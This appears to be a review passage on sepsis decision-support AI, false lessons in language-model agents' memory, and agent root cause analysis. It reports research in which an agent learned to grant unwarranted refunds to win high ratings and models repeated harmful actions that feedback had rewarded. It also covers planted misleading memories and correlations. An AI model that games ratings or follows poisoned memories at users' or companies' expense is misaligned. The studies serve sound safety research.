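In 2019, the AI Clinician's developers called it a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" to direct treatment. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* had announced plans to try the system in British hospitals when the original paper appeared. Two observational studies followed. A registry lists the first, Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, as enrolling patients. The second, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), was to run the system in real time with 64 patients between February and June 2023. Its registry entry was last updated in February 2023 and lists its status as unknown. No results from either study appear to be public.

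The wider field also lacks prospective randomized trials. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, calls this a major barrier to using such systems and says that the assumption of no unmeasured confounding is "rarely true". A newer system that learned when to give vasopressin, a vasopressor, projected 19% lower odds of death in a 2025 study of more than 14,000 patients. *ABC'S of AI* reports an E-value of 1.46 for that study, so a hidden factor only moderately associated with both the drug and death could explain the result.

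Komorowski, the AI Clinician's first author, now describes a problem much like the one Ren and Liao studied. In *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence*, Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026) write that current models cannot distinguish sepsis that doctors might reverse from sepsis that is part of dying. They call for training labels that include patients' other illnesses and end-of-life care, so that models don't learn to count every death as a treatment failure.

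Doctors can correct some of an AI system's bad advice if they make the final decision. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) evaluated an AI system on the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. Its recommendations improved on the original decisions overall but were significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians six complex decisions. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, but would have done so only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the advice.

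## How do language-model agents draw false lessons from past runs?

Imitation learners and offline reinforcement learners store what they learn in a policy's parameters, but a language-model agent can also learn while its parameters stay fixed. After a run, the agent writes notes about what happened, and a program copies some of them into the model's prompt before a later run. These notes are the agent's memory, so a false conclusion in them can influence the agent after a single run.

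### How agents store and retrieve experience

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, describe the cycle in two steps:

Run: τ_t ∼ π(· | x_t, S_{t−1})

Update: S_t = U(S_{t−1}, τ_t)

The fixed policy π handles task x_t using S_{t−1}, the memory from earlier runs. This produces τ_t, a record of what the agent saw and did. The updater U, usually also a language model, then revises the memory.

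Agents differ in what they keep from past runs. AgentNet, a system of cooperating agents, saves whole records of successful and failed runs. ReasoningBank, a method for writing lessons, condenses each run into at most three short items, each with a title, a sentence on when to use it and the advice. It gives the model different instructions for successes and failures.

A large memory does not fit into a prompt, so a program has to choose which notes to include. The memory systems A-Mem and Mem0 turn each note into a vector, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. They then retrieve the notes whose vectors best match the current task. A common score is the inner product

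φ(q, m) = ⟨q, h_m⟩

where q is the vector for the task and h_m the vector for note m. Two other systems, G-Memory and AriGraph, store notes as nodes in a graph and follow the links between them. As *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) points out, none of the four checks whether a note has a causal relation to the task.

Suppose an agent writes: "Checkout was slow. Restarted the payment service. Response times recovered in five minutes." This note is useful if the restart fixed the problem. But the agent would write the same words if a traffic surge happened to end during the restart, and the note would have the same embedding vector and get the same similarity score the next time checkout slowed down. The score measures only how similar the note is to the new problem. Retrieving more notes may not help, because agents write about what they did. A search for slow checkouts could return five incidents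 with restarts and none that ended without a restart.

### The refund that earned a high rating

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which an agent learned a false lesson. The model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct acted as a customer service agent for 100 rounds, using AgentNet's method of saving and retrieving past runs. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test queries and recorded how often its answers worked against the interests of the customer or the company.

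The agent's behavior was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. From then on it treated refunds as the way to get high ratings. Shao and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that offers refunds to customers who have not asked for them.

The refund probably did cause the high rating. The agent mistakenly treated the rating as a measure of good service, but a customer may also give a high rating in return for money they were not owed. The American health risk scores had a similar flaw, because they used the cost of care as a measure of need. In both cases, the number could rise without any change in what it was supposed to measure.

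The run illustrates the problem clearly but is limited evidence. It involved one model, and with ten test queries, a single answer changes the rate by ten percentage points. Shao and colleagues inferred the cause of the collapse from the order of events in the logs. Deleting the memory of that refund and repeating the run would be a stronger test.

They also ran a more controlled experiment with 40 handwritten cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contained past actions, the feedback on them and a new query. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated what had earned good feedback even though it harmed the user or the company. In one medical case, the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Without the past actions and feedback, none of the seven models gave a harmful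 answer in any case.

That comparison shows that the memories caused the harmful answers. But the researchers wrote the memories, so the 60% does not estimate how often agents would go wrong in real use. Telling the models to treat memories as references and decide independently reduced the average rate of harmful answers from 71.8% to 51.4%.

### When users reward the wrong answer

In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of misleading notes and misleading ratings. They gave nine models both correct and misleading notes in 108 test cases on subjects such as health, finance and food safety. Each case had three rounds of related questions, and the agent's answers went into its memory after each round. In some runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticized cautious answers.

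In the first round, the models gave unsafe answers 76% of the time on average. By the third round, the rate was 75% without a biased user and 86% with one who rewarded unsafe answers. Adding the agents' own answers to memory therefore made little difference by itself.

The notes clearly mattered in these cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 27% of first-round questions without memory and 67% with it. But in a separate set of 83 cases, in which agents used tools such as email, the two models that Xie and colleagues tested both ways failed about as often without memory as with it, so the high failure rates in those cases are not evidence against memory.

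Some of the notes were misleading because they left things out. A memory that includes the gains from highly leveraged investments but not the losses, for example, makes the strategy look safe. Other notes gave a false cause. One attributed an older person's injury-free exercise to a youthful mindset, and an agent could repeat this explanation while ignoring the person's physical condition.

A safety warning in the prompt lowered the first-round rate from 76% to 56%. Giving agents a tool for correcting their notes lowered it to 38%. The agents could also search the web in that test, which may explain some of the improvement.

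### Lessons written after bad luck

In these tests, researchers chose the content of the misleading notes. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) asked whether models write misleading notes themselves when a sound decision turns out badly by chance.

The study used 256 invented tasks, such as sending invoices or rebuilding a search index. Each task had two tools that did the same job at the same cost, and a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%, so one more success or failure could not change which was better.

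Nakayashiki scripted a run in which an agent used one of the tools, and decided in advance whether the tool would succeed. In the most important condition, the agent chose the better tool because of its record, and the tool failed with a temporary error. A language model read an account of this run and wrote a lesson from it, following ReasoningBank's instruction for failures. A new session of the same model received the log, the previous run's result and one memory item, then named the tool it would use first in the next run.

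Nakayashiki published the design and planned analysis before running the test on 11 models on October 9, 2026. The test produced 90,084 valid answers. The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool.

| Previous run | With the lesson from that run | With an irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|
| Better tool failed | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A failure might put a model off the better tool even without a lesson. To allow for this, the study used a difference-in-differences. It takes the change between the two rows when the model has the lesson, then subtracts the change when it has an irrelevant fact:

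(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

The 95% interval runs from 9.7 to 12.6 points. The model already had the log and the result of the failed run, so the lesson had this effect without adding any new observations.

The lesson misled models only when they were also told of a failure. When the previous run had succeeded, models with a lesson written from a failure chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time. The lesson may have misled models through its advice or by mentioning the failure a second time. A memory item that reported the failure without advice would help separate these explanations, but the study did not include one.

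In one task, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if a backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other one in the same run. This is sensible advice for recovering from an error, but in the next session the agent applied it to the first choice of a new run. It picked a tool that had succeeded 196 times out of 365 instead of one that had succeeded 309 times, which raised the chance of failure from 15% to 46%. After a similar failure, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that about one run in eight could be expected to fail and that the agent should keep using the more reliable tool.

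### How much of the effect is a mistake?

Half of the logs included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events. The effect was 4.2 points in tasks with that statement and 18.1 points in tasks without it. Without the statement, it could be reasonable to suspect that a tool that had just failed was still broken. The 4.2-point effect is therefore a better estimate of clear error than the 11.2-point average, which includes some choices that a careful engineer might defend.

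The average also hides large differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in any of the four conditions in the table. The effect was 35.2 points for Qwen 3.8 Max and 27.7 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model read only its own lessons, so the study cannot show whether the affected models wrote worse lessons or applied them less carefully.

A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect on which tool models chose for the next run. They chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time when given the lesson from that success and 0.3% of the time when given an irrelevant fact. The difference-in-differences was 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5.

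ReasoningBank's instructions may explain part of this contrast. After a failure, the model has to explain why the run failed and suggest how to prevent it, which assumes that the agent did something wrong. The log may also have helped the models avoid a false lesson, because it plainly showed the lucky tool's poor record. The refund agent had no comparable record to weigh against its high rating. But the two conditions differed in more than luck, since the scripted agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool and none for choosing the worse one.

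### Changing how agents write lessons

Nakayashiki also tested two changes to the writing instruction. The first added a three-sentence note telling the model to judge the decision by the information available before the outcome, and to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. The second replaced the separate instructions for successes and failures with a single one, which told the model to say so if nothing needed to change. The table shows how often models chose the worse tool after the better one had failed, for the six most affected models and for all 11 together.

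| Model | Original instruction | With added note | Single instruction | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| All 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

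Both changes helped on average, but neither clearly helped Mistral Large 4, so an engineer would have to test them on the model in use. Every failure in the study was pure chance, but in a live service, some failures mean that a tool has broken. The changes may do harm there, because an instruction that makes a model slower to blame the tool could delay a necessary switch.

Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 often chose the worse tool after reading lessons they had written from a failure. When Nakayashiki instead planted a note ordering them to use that tool without giving a reason, Kimi never obeyed it and Grok did so in 4 of 1,024 answers. A test for malicious notes would therefore not have revealed the problem in every model. Searching the notes for suspicious tool names would not have worked either, because none of Grok's lessons from those failures named the worse tool.

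### False beliefs in memory files

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that kept notes over a longer period. The researchers placed 13 copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island with some cubes, a rock and a ring, and gave them 30 hours and no goal. Every hour, the researchers restored the island and cleared the agents' context, so only their files carried over.

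The notes were useful overall. In a later one-hour test, the experienced agents placed an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for agents without notes. But one agent had wrongly written that placing blocks did not stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. It was among the weakest tower builders in the group. When the researchers deleted every mention of this belief and tested the agent again, it built significantly taller towers.

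The two sets of runs differed only in the text in the files, so this is strong evidence that the false belief did harm. But the evidence comes from a single agent, which the researchers chose because it had done badly. Another agent recorded as fact that the rock could not be placed, then tried again at a greater height and succeeded. An agent that trusts such a note has little reason to try again, and the agents rarely deleted anything they had written.

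Some agents also invented mechanisms. One concluded that the ring flew farther than other objects because its stable shape gave it an aerodynamic advantage. The simulation does not model aerodynamics, and the measurements the agent compared were not comparable.

### Lessons that are too general or too narrow

Zhao and colleagues checked by hand how often agents drew faulty lessons from failed runs. With Qwen3.5-27B and ReasoningBank, 47% of the memory updates in simulated household tasks and 53% in a tool-use benchmark missed the real cause of the failure or blamed something else. About 30% of updates turned an observation into a rule that was too general or too certain. For example, one agent learned that it had to go back before starting a new search, but recorded a rule to always go back from a results page.

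GPT-5.6 Sol did better but still misidentified causes in 25% to 39% of updates, depending on the benchmark. It used a different method, which revises the program around the model instead of a set of lessons. The conditions were deliberately hard, since each model had already failed every task three times and nobody told the agents whether a run had succeeded or what had gone wrong. Agents that receive clear error reports may diagnose failures more accurately.

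The researchers then kept only the lessons they had verified as correct. Agents became somewhat better at the tasks that had produced the lessons, but in four of five comparisons on new tasks, they scored no higher than agents without lessons. Many correct lessons were too closely tied to the steps of the original task. Palcuie's note about Anthropic's cache was similarly limited. It corrected Claude's reading of one graph, but Claude still misread others.

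Agents improved more on new tasks when they learned from successful runs than when they learned from failures. A successful run shows a whole procedure that worked, which a failed run does not. But an agent can succeed for reasons unrelated to its choices, so a successful run may include steps that contributed nothing.

### Correlations planted in memory

*The Trap of Trajectory* tests three kinds of spurious pattern in memory. One is explicit confounding, in which the records include the common cause behind a correlation. In simulated household tasks, going to the fridge first had a correlation of 0.62 with success because both were typical of tasks that involved cooling food. The correlation fell to 0.03 once the researchers controlled for task type.

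In unmeasured confounding, the common cause is missing from the records. For example, well-trained agents explored in a spiral and succeeded more often, but the memory did not record how well an agent had been trained. The remaining pattern, collider bias, comes from selection. Efficient cooling and a lucky pickup location both shorten a run, so a memory system that selects for short runs can make the location appear to matter for success.

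The researchers found 21,972 such pairs in records of household tasks, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. They planted the pairs in agents' memories and measured how often the agents relied on them. Without memory, Qwen3.6-27B gave answers that fitted the spurious patterns in 7% to 21% of cases, depending on the task and the type of pattern. With any of the four memory systems, the figure was between 32% and 88%. Memory also made the model more accurate on ordinary tasks.

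A large difference is unsurprising because an agent without memory never saw the planted records. The comparison shows that agents use misleading records when they have them, but not how often such records appear when researchers don't plant them. The paper also describes unmeasured confounding as the hardest type outside the conversation data. Its results support this for Llama 4, but for Qwen, unmeasured confounding had the highest rate in only five of the 12 comparisons and collider bias in the other seven.

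Some of the benchmark's questions also blur the difference between forecasting and acting. One is whether a task will succeed, given that the agent went to the fridge first, and the benchmark counts "yes" as the spurious answer. If early fridge visits usually accompany success, "yes" may be a good forecast. Another is whether the agent should keep exploring in a spiral. The correlation is a poor guide to that decision, because exploring in a spiral does not make an agent better trained.

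### How CAMEL tries to correct memory

The paper's proposed remedy, CAMEL, changes the vectors used to find notes and leaves their text alone. It assumes that notes written during the same step share a situation, such as the room the agent is in, and that this shared part causes spurious matches. For each note m in step s, it subtracts the average vector of that step, μ⁽ˢ⁾:

h̃_m = h_m − μ⁽ˢ⁾

As a simplified example, suppose the first number in a vector represents a note's content and the second represents the room. Two notes written in the kitchen have the vectors (1, 5) and (3, 5). Their average is (2, 5), and subtracting it leaves (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The notes still differ in content, but the kitchen no longer affects which note the program retrieves.

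CAMEL also decides whether to store a note by how much it differs from existing notes, without considering whether the run succeeded. This is meant to prevent the selection effect behind collider bias. At retrieval, it looks for directions v₁, …, v_L in which notes vary more between steps than within them. It treats these directions as non-causal and computes how far each note extends along them:

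σ(m) = median over ℓ of |⟨v_ℓ, h̃_m⟩|

Notes with a low σ move to the top of the list. The program still retrieves the same notes, but in a different order.

The method's weak point is its assumption that whatever the notes in a step share is irrelevant. If an agent writes several notes during an outage caused by a full disk, their advice may be correct only because the disk is full. Back-door adjustment would compare cases in which the disk was in the same state, whereas subtracting the shared part could make those cases harder to find.

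The reported improvements are large. For Llama 4 with G-Memory on household tasks, reliance on explicit confounding fell from 41.9% to 22.9%, on unmeasured confounding from 57.6% to 38.3%, and on collider bias from 34.2% to 15.8%. Accuracy on ordinary tasks rose from 83.4% to 91.0%.

But the improvements are strangely uniform. Across four kinds of task with G-Memory and AriGraph, the rate for unmeasured confounding fell by exactly 19.3 points in all eight comparisons. The rate for explicit confounding fell by 19.0 points in seven of the eight, and the rate for collider bias by 18.4 points in seven. Separate experiments with random variation would very rarely match to a tenth of a point this many times. Other researchers should reproduce these results before anyone relies on them.

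### From invented tasks to live systems

None of these experiments measures how often agents in real companies write false lessons or how much harm those lessons do. The effect in *Lessons from Luck* could do little harm in practice. Suppose an agent performs a task 1,000 times with a tool that succeeds 85% of the time, while the alternative succeeds 55% of the time. The better tool will fail about 150 times. At the study's average effect of 11.2 points, lessons would make the agent switch after about 17 of those failures, which would add about five failed runs. At Qwen's rate, lessons would add about 16 failed runs.

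This estimate assumes that the agent returns to the better tool after each switch. Nakayashiki tested one lesson that a model read once, but a deployed agent may accumulate hundreds of notes and retrieve several that repeat the same mistake. It may also retrieve contradictory notes, which could make any single lesson less influential. The models in the study also had access to an accurate log, and an agent that has only its notes might rely on them more heavily.

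Live systems also make it harder to tell whether an action worked. In the simulations, the researchers knew which tool was better and which refund was unreasonable. An operations agent usually sees only that a service recovered after it acted, so it can record a repair as successful when the service recovered for another reason.

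## Can language-model agents tell causes from symptoms in telemetry?

Root cause analysis means finding the fault that started a failure, as opposed to the symptoms it produced. An agent does this using telemetry, the metrics, logs and traces that a running system emits. Its answers are hard to grade in a live system, where engineers often cannot be sure what caused a failure. Researchers avoid this problem by injecting faults into a test system. Because they intervened, they know the true cause and can compare it with the agent's answer.

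Most of the test systems consist of microservices, small programs that call one another over a network. A fault usually spreads from a service to the services that call it. If a shop's web page calls the cart service and the cart service calls the inventory service, an inventory failure breaks the cart first and then the page. The most noticeable symptoms may therefore come from a service that has no fault of its own.

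Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, ran several diagnostic methods on one such failure. A faulty setting left the inventory service's network address with no program behind it. The cart's error rate rose from 1.7% to 32.5%, and its log filled with refused connections. Inventory reported no errors because the requests reaching it had fallen from about 1,450 a minute to none.

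A statistical method that looks for metrics rising above their normal level ranked the inventory service's traffic second to last out of 373 metrics. An agent called mABC, which follows the chain of failing calls, stopped at the cart service and blamed it. Another agent, FoA, also blamed the cart service, because the fixed procedure it had selected did not include reading the logs. A language model that could write its own database queries found refused connections, checked the inventory service's traffic and identified the right service.

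According to *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025), the faulty service shows the most prominent symptom in most cases in the popular public datasets for root cause analysis, so simple correlation is enough to find it. A high score on those datasets is therefore weak evidence that an agent can tell a cause from a symptom.

### Repairs that follow a wrong diagnosis

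*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents 90 harder problems in live test systems, with faults ranging from wrong settings to failing disks. The agent can query the telemetry and change the system. It first submits a diagnosis, then attempts a mitigation, an action that restores service.

A language model grades the agent's diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault is, what kind it is and how far it extends. The diagnosis passes if at least seven answers are favorable. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, these grades agreed with a human expert's 95% of the time. Separate programs check whether the agent has removed the fault and the system is healthy again.

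The researchers tested Stratus, an agent designed for operations, and two general programming agents, Claude Code and Codex. Each agent attempted every problem three times, both with and without noise (brief, harmless disturbances unrelated to the fault). The last two columns of the table cover runs without noise.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis, without / with noise | Successful mitigation, without / with noise | Mitigation after correct diagnosis | Mitigation after wrong diagnosis |
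|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 89% | 62% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 68% | 22% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 76% | 35% |

Across runs with and without noise, mitigation succeeded in 68% to 89% of cases after a correct diagnosis, and 25 to 46 percentage points less often after a wrong one. Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet misdiagnosed the fault in 38.5% of runs but still repaired it in 61.5% of those. Since it repaired the fault in 78.5% of all noise-free runs, about three in ten of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. Across all agents and conditions, that share ranged from 16% to 36%.

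Some of these repairs worked because the agent matched a familiar symptom to a familiar remedy. In others, the agent noticed that the failure persisted and tried something else. Stratus with Sonnet averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. It may have understood the fault by the end, but the benchmark graded only its first explanation. A diagnosis marked wrong could also be partly right, since one that named the correct service but got the details wrong would fail with six favorable answers.

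Clark and colleagues take the gap of 25 to 46 points as a sign that a good diagnosis guides the repair. This is plausible, but the gap is only a correlation. A difficult problem makes both the diagnosis and the repair more likely to fail, so difficulty is a confounder. Giving the correct diagnosis to a random half of the agents would measure how much it helps.

Whether a repair counts as successful also depends on how the benchmark checks it. In ITBench, an earlier benchmark, a program that only restarted components could pass 8 of the 18 mitigation problems, because restarting cleared the alert even though the defect remained. SREGym checks the state of the system instead of the alert.

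### Stopping at the first plausible anomaly

Noise made diagnosis 2 to 11 points worse for all four pairings of agent and model. It had little effect on mitigation for three of them, but Stratus with Sonnet lost 17 points and often ran out of time.

The researchers read the records of the runs and found that every agent tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause. In one problem, the front end of a shop had lost a setting it needed. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the front end in any run. Stratus blamed a different service with a low memory limit, and Claude Code blamed the system that collects traces.

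In another problem, someone had changed a database password, and a service that used the database kept crashing. Agents often blamed a shortage of memory because the service had a low memory limit. But they had also seen that the service could reach the database over the network but not log in, which pointed to the password. In one run, the agent mentioned the password command several times and still blamed memory. Low memory limits were normal in these applications, so they did little to explain why a service had just started to crash.

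Agents did worst when a failure had two interacting causes or began below the application level. The failures with two causes included metastable failures, which sustain themselves after the trigger has gone. In one example, services give up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retry it up to 30 times, so a brief slowdown sets off enough retries to keep the system overloaded. To explain these failures, an agent has to connect a bad setting in the application with a limit on its computing resources, and no agent identified both. Agents sometimes repaired the system anyway by correcting the setting and restarting the services.

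In the disk problem, a failing disk made databases crash with input/output errors. None of the nine runs without noise identified the disk, and the agents blamed the application or its users' traffic. But only 13 of the 90 problems involved failure types new to SREGym, so the scores for these problems are imprecise. Claude Code even diagnosed and repaired more of them with noise (49%) than without it (28%).

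### Causal errors in 48,000 runs

Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, simplified the task to isolate the models' reasoning. Each model received a list of alerts instead of raw telemetry and could consult a map of the dependencies between the system's components. The researchers tested six open-weight models on 300 faults from two systems, for a total of 48,000 runs. The highest rate at which a model's first answer named both the right component and the right type of fault was 31% on one system and 3.5% on the other. Random guessing would have scored 2% and 0.1%.

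From these runs they drew up a list of 16 kinds of reasoning failure, three of which directly concern causation:

- Confused provenance: blaming the component where a symptom appeared instead of the source of the fault.
- Temporal misordering: claiming a cause that came after its supposed effect.
- Spurious causal attribution: claiming a causal link that neither the alerts nor the map supports.

GPT-5 labeled the failures in 3,073 runs, and two of the researchers checked a sample of 30. The most common group of failures, on average, included temporal misordering, spurious attribution, invented evidence and weak evidence.

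The failures most closely linked to wrong answers were fixing on one explanation early, repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily and not revising a belief after contrary evidence. When one of these was present, the rate of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower. Surprisingly, agents were correct more often when they confused where information came from.

That last result is misleading because each model had to give three hypotheses, and the study counted a run as correct if any of them was right and as confused if any of them was confused. A run counted as both if the model named the true cause first and then added a symptom to fill the list. The study therefore shows that causal errors are common, but not how often they lead to a wrong answer.

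Removing traces often made the models' answers slightly better, even though traces show which service called which and so should help with causal questions. Removing metrics typically made the models 7 to 15 points worse at locating the fault. The trace alerts were numerous and noisy, and models that concentrated on calls tended to ignore other connections, such as two services sharing a machine. These results may not apply to current agents, since the models tested were small or old, from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to Command R+ with 104 billion.

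### Right answers without a causal path

An agent can name the faulty service without knowing how the fault caused the symptoms. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) argues that a benchmark that labels only the final answer cannot show whether an agent reasoned from evidence or had "keyword luck". Bi and colleagues cite audits in which simple rules, or guesses without telemetry, scored highly on some benchmarks.

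In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) labeled the whole route from fault to symptom in 500 cases. They knew which fault had been injected, so they could trace its effects forward instead of working backward from the symptoms. Across 11 leading models, agents named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%, so about one in five of these diagnoses lacked a verified causal explanation. Agents identified the exact set of faulty services in only 20.7% of cases.

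Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, measured the same gap in 5,000 runs. They compared the path each agent reported with a path that people had checked, using two scores. If V is the set of services the agent reported, E its set of causal links, and V* and E* the true sets, then

Node F1 = 2|V ∩ V*| / (|V| + |V*|)

Edge F1 = 2|E ∩ E*| / (|E| + |E*|)

In the shop example, the true links run from inventory to the cart and from the cart to the web page. Suppose an agent reports all three services and the correct link from the cart to the page, but links inventory directly to the page instead of to the cart. Its node score is 1 because it found every affected service, but its edge score is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5 because it got part of the fault's path wrong.

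In the study, nine agents ran on Qwen3.5-plus, and one of them, ThinkDepth.ai, also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. ThinkDepth.ai named the right service in 79.2% of cases with Qwen and 90.0% with Sonnet. But when it was right, its account of how the fault spread was about as complete with either model. Its edge score was 0.66 with Qwen and 0.67 with Sonnet, and its node score was 0.83 and 0.82.

The number of steps between the fault and the service that raised the alarm also affected accuracy. With Qwen, ThinkDepth.ai's accuracy fell from 85.5% at two steps to 57.1% at five. With Sonnet, it fell from 88.2% to 85.7%.

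*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents had looked at before they answered. The benchmark contains 754 failures, each saved as a snapshot so that every agent works from the same data. For each failure, it lists the facts an agent must establish to justify the diagnosis but doesn't prescribe the commands for finding them. For example, if payments fail because a database has become read-only, an agent should identify the service that the payment service depends on and read that service's log, where the database's refusals appear.

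The best of 11 models identified both the faulty component and the type of fault in 78% of cases on one system and 68% on the other. In 33.1% and 29.4% of cases, GPT-5 gave the right answer without collecting all the necessary evidence.

The problem extends beyond microservices to data pipelines, where an error can spread without any alarm. In the main example in *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027), an out-of-date exchange rate makes a dashboard show daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million. Seven proprietary models found the root cause in 48% of the study's cases on average. In 18% of those correct answers, the agent had inspected fewer than half of the items on the accepted path from the fault to the symptom.

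These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Kwok and colleagues accept only one path per case, so an agent that found other good evidence loses credit. Experienced engineers also skip steps when they recognize a failure. If a repair depends only on which service is at fault, a lucky answer works as well as a well-supported one. But an agent that names a service because it is a frequent culprit will be wrong when something else fails, and a person reviewing its answer will have no evidence that reveals the mistake.

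### Results for newer models

Newer models have overtaken those tested in all of these studies. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* reported that even leading models scored below 50% on diagnosing incidents in Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. By October, several newer models had scored much higher on a different set of problems, 90 cases that Bi and colleagues took from eight public datasets. They gave the models the telemetry with few instructions on how to investigate. The table shows how often each model's first answer was a true root cause when the model worked through Codex, which let it write its own analysis code.

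| Model | Correct first answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 87.0% |

The best method without a language model scored 38.9%, and random guessing would score 5.5%. Claude Haiku 5.5, using a simpler program for querying the data, scored 71.1%. The researchers could not afford to test some other leading models, such as Fable, Opus and Argon.

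The newer models are clearly better at finding faulty components, but these scores are not comparable with SREGym's. The agents only had to name a component, not describe or repair the fault, and nobody graded the causal path. The researchers had also removed cases with unclear or missing evidence. Even so, Bi and colleagues found that the most accurate setup missed about one case in nine.

### Was the evidence missing, missed or misread?

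An agent can fail to identify a cause because the telemetry contains no sign of it, because the agent never looks at the sign, or because it misinterprets the sign. Each failure needs a different remedy, and better monitoring helps only with the first. When Claude mistook cache failures at Anthropic for heavy demand, for example, a graph of cache losses would have helped only if Claude had opened it and read it correctly.

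Missing evidence accounts for some failures on older benchmarks. Bi and colleagues screened 542 published cases and excluded 56 because neither a language model nor an automatic check could find any trace of the fault in the data, so an agent could have diagnosed those cases only by luck.

Lu and colleagues focused on the other two explanations. They read all 154 wrong diagnoses by ThinkDepth.ai and recorded the mistakes in each. A single run could contain several, and the table lists those most relevant to confusing causes with symptoms.

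| Mistake | Sonnet 4.6 (50 failed runs) | Qwen3.5-plus (104 failed runs) |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence not retrieved** | | |
| Did not compare with the period before the failure | 26% | 52% |
| Did not test the claimed link between two services | 54% | 68% |
| Did not check the resources of a named component | 34% | 63% |
| Did not check that the cause came before the symptom | 4% | 9% |
| **Evidence misread** | | |
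| Took silence or missing data as a sign of health | 30% | 44% |
| Trusted the loudest anomaly | 42% | 33% |
| Misunderstood what a signal meant, such as which side of a call had failed | 86% | 62% |

In failed runs, Qwen more often did not check the signals, while Sonnet more often checked them but misread them. This does not show that Sonnet misread signals more often overall, because the figures exclude successful runs and Sonnet failed less than half as often as Qwen.

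To test whether such mistakes cause wrong answers, the researchers ran the agents with their program DiagGuard, which shows the agent what data exist before it starts, reminds it of the checks it tends to skip, and makes it reconcile its answer with the evidence before submitting. Accuracy rose in all 14 combinations of agent, model and dataset, by 3.5 to 35.1 points. In one set of 684 pairs of runs, the agent failed to test a claimed link in 57% of runs without DiagGuard and 45% with it. Misunderstood signals did not become less common (12% without it and 14% with it). Reminders seem to help agents find evidence more than interpret it.

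Results from newer models support the same conclusion. When Bi and colleagues replaced GPT-6 Luna with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, the agents examined the faulty component in only two to five more cases out of 100, but their accuracy rose by 14 to 18 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from drawing better conclusions from data that the weaker model had usually seen too.

Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, removed differences in retrieval by extracting the anomalies in advance and giving GPT-5.2 the same ones each time. They used cases from the original OpenRCA benchmark. For each case, a second agent that knew the answer looked for a chain of evidence leading to it. If it found one that the first agent had not followed, the researchers classed the failure as bad reasoning. If it found none, they attributed the failure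 to the data. This method probably overcounts reasoning failures, because an agent that knows the answer can build a plausible chain from evidence that would not have singled it out.

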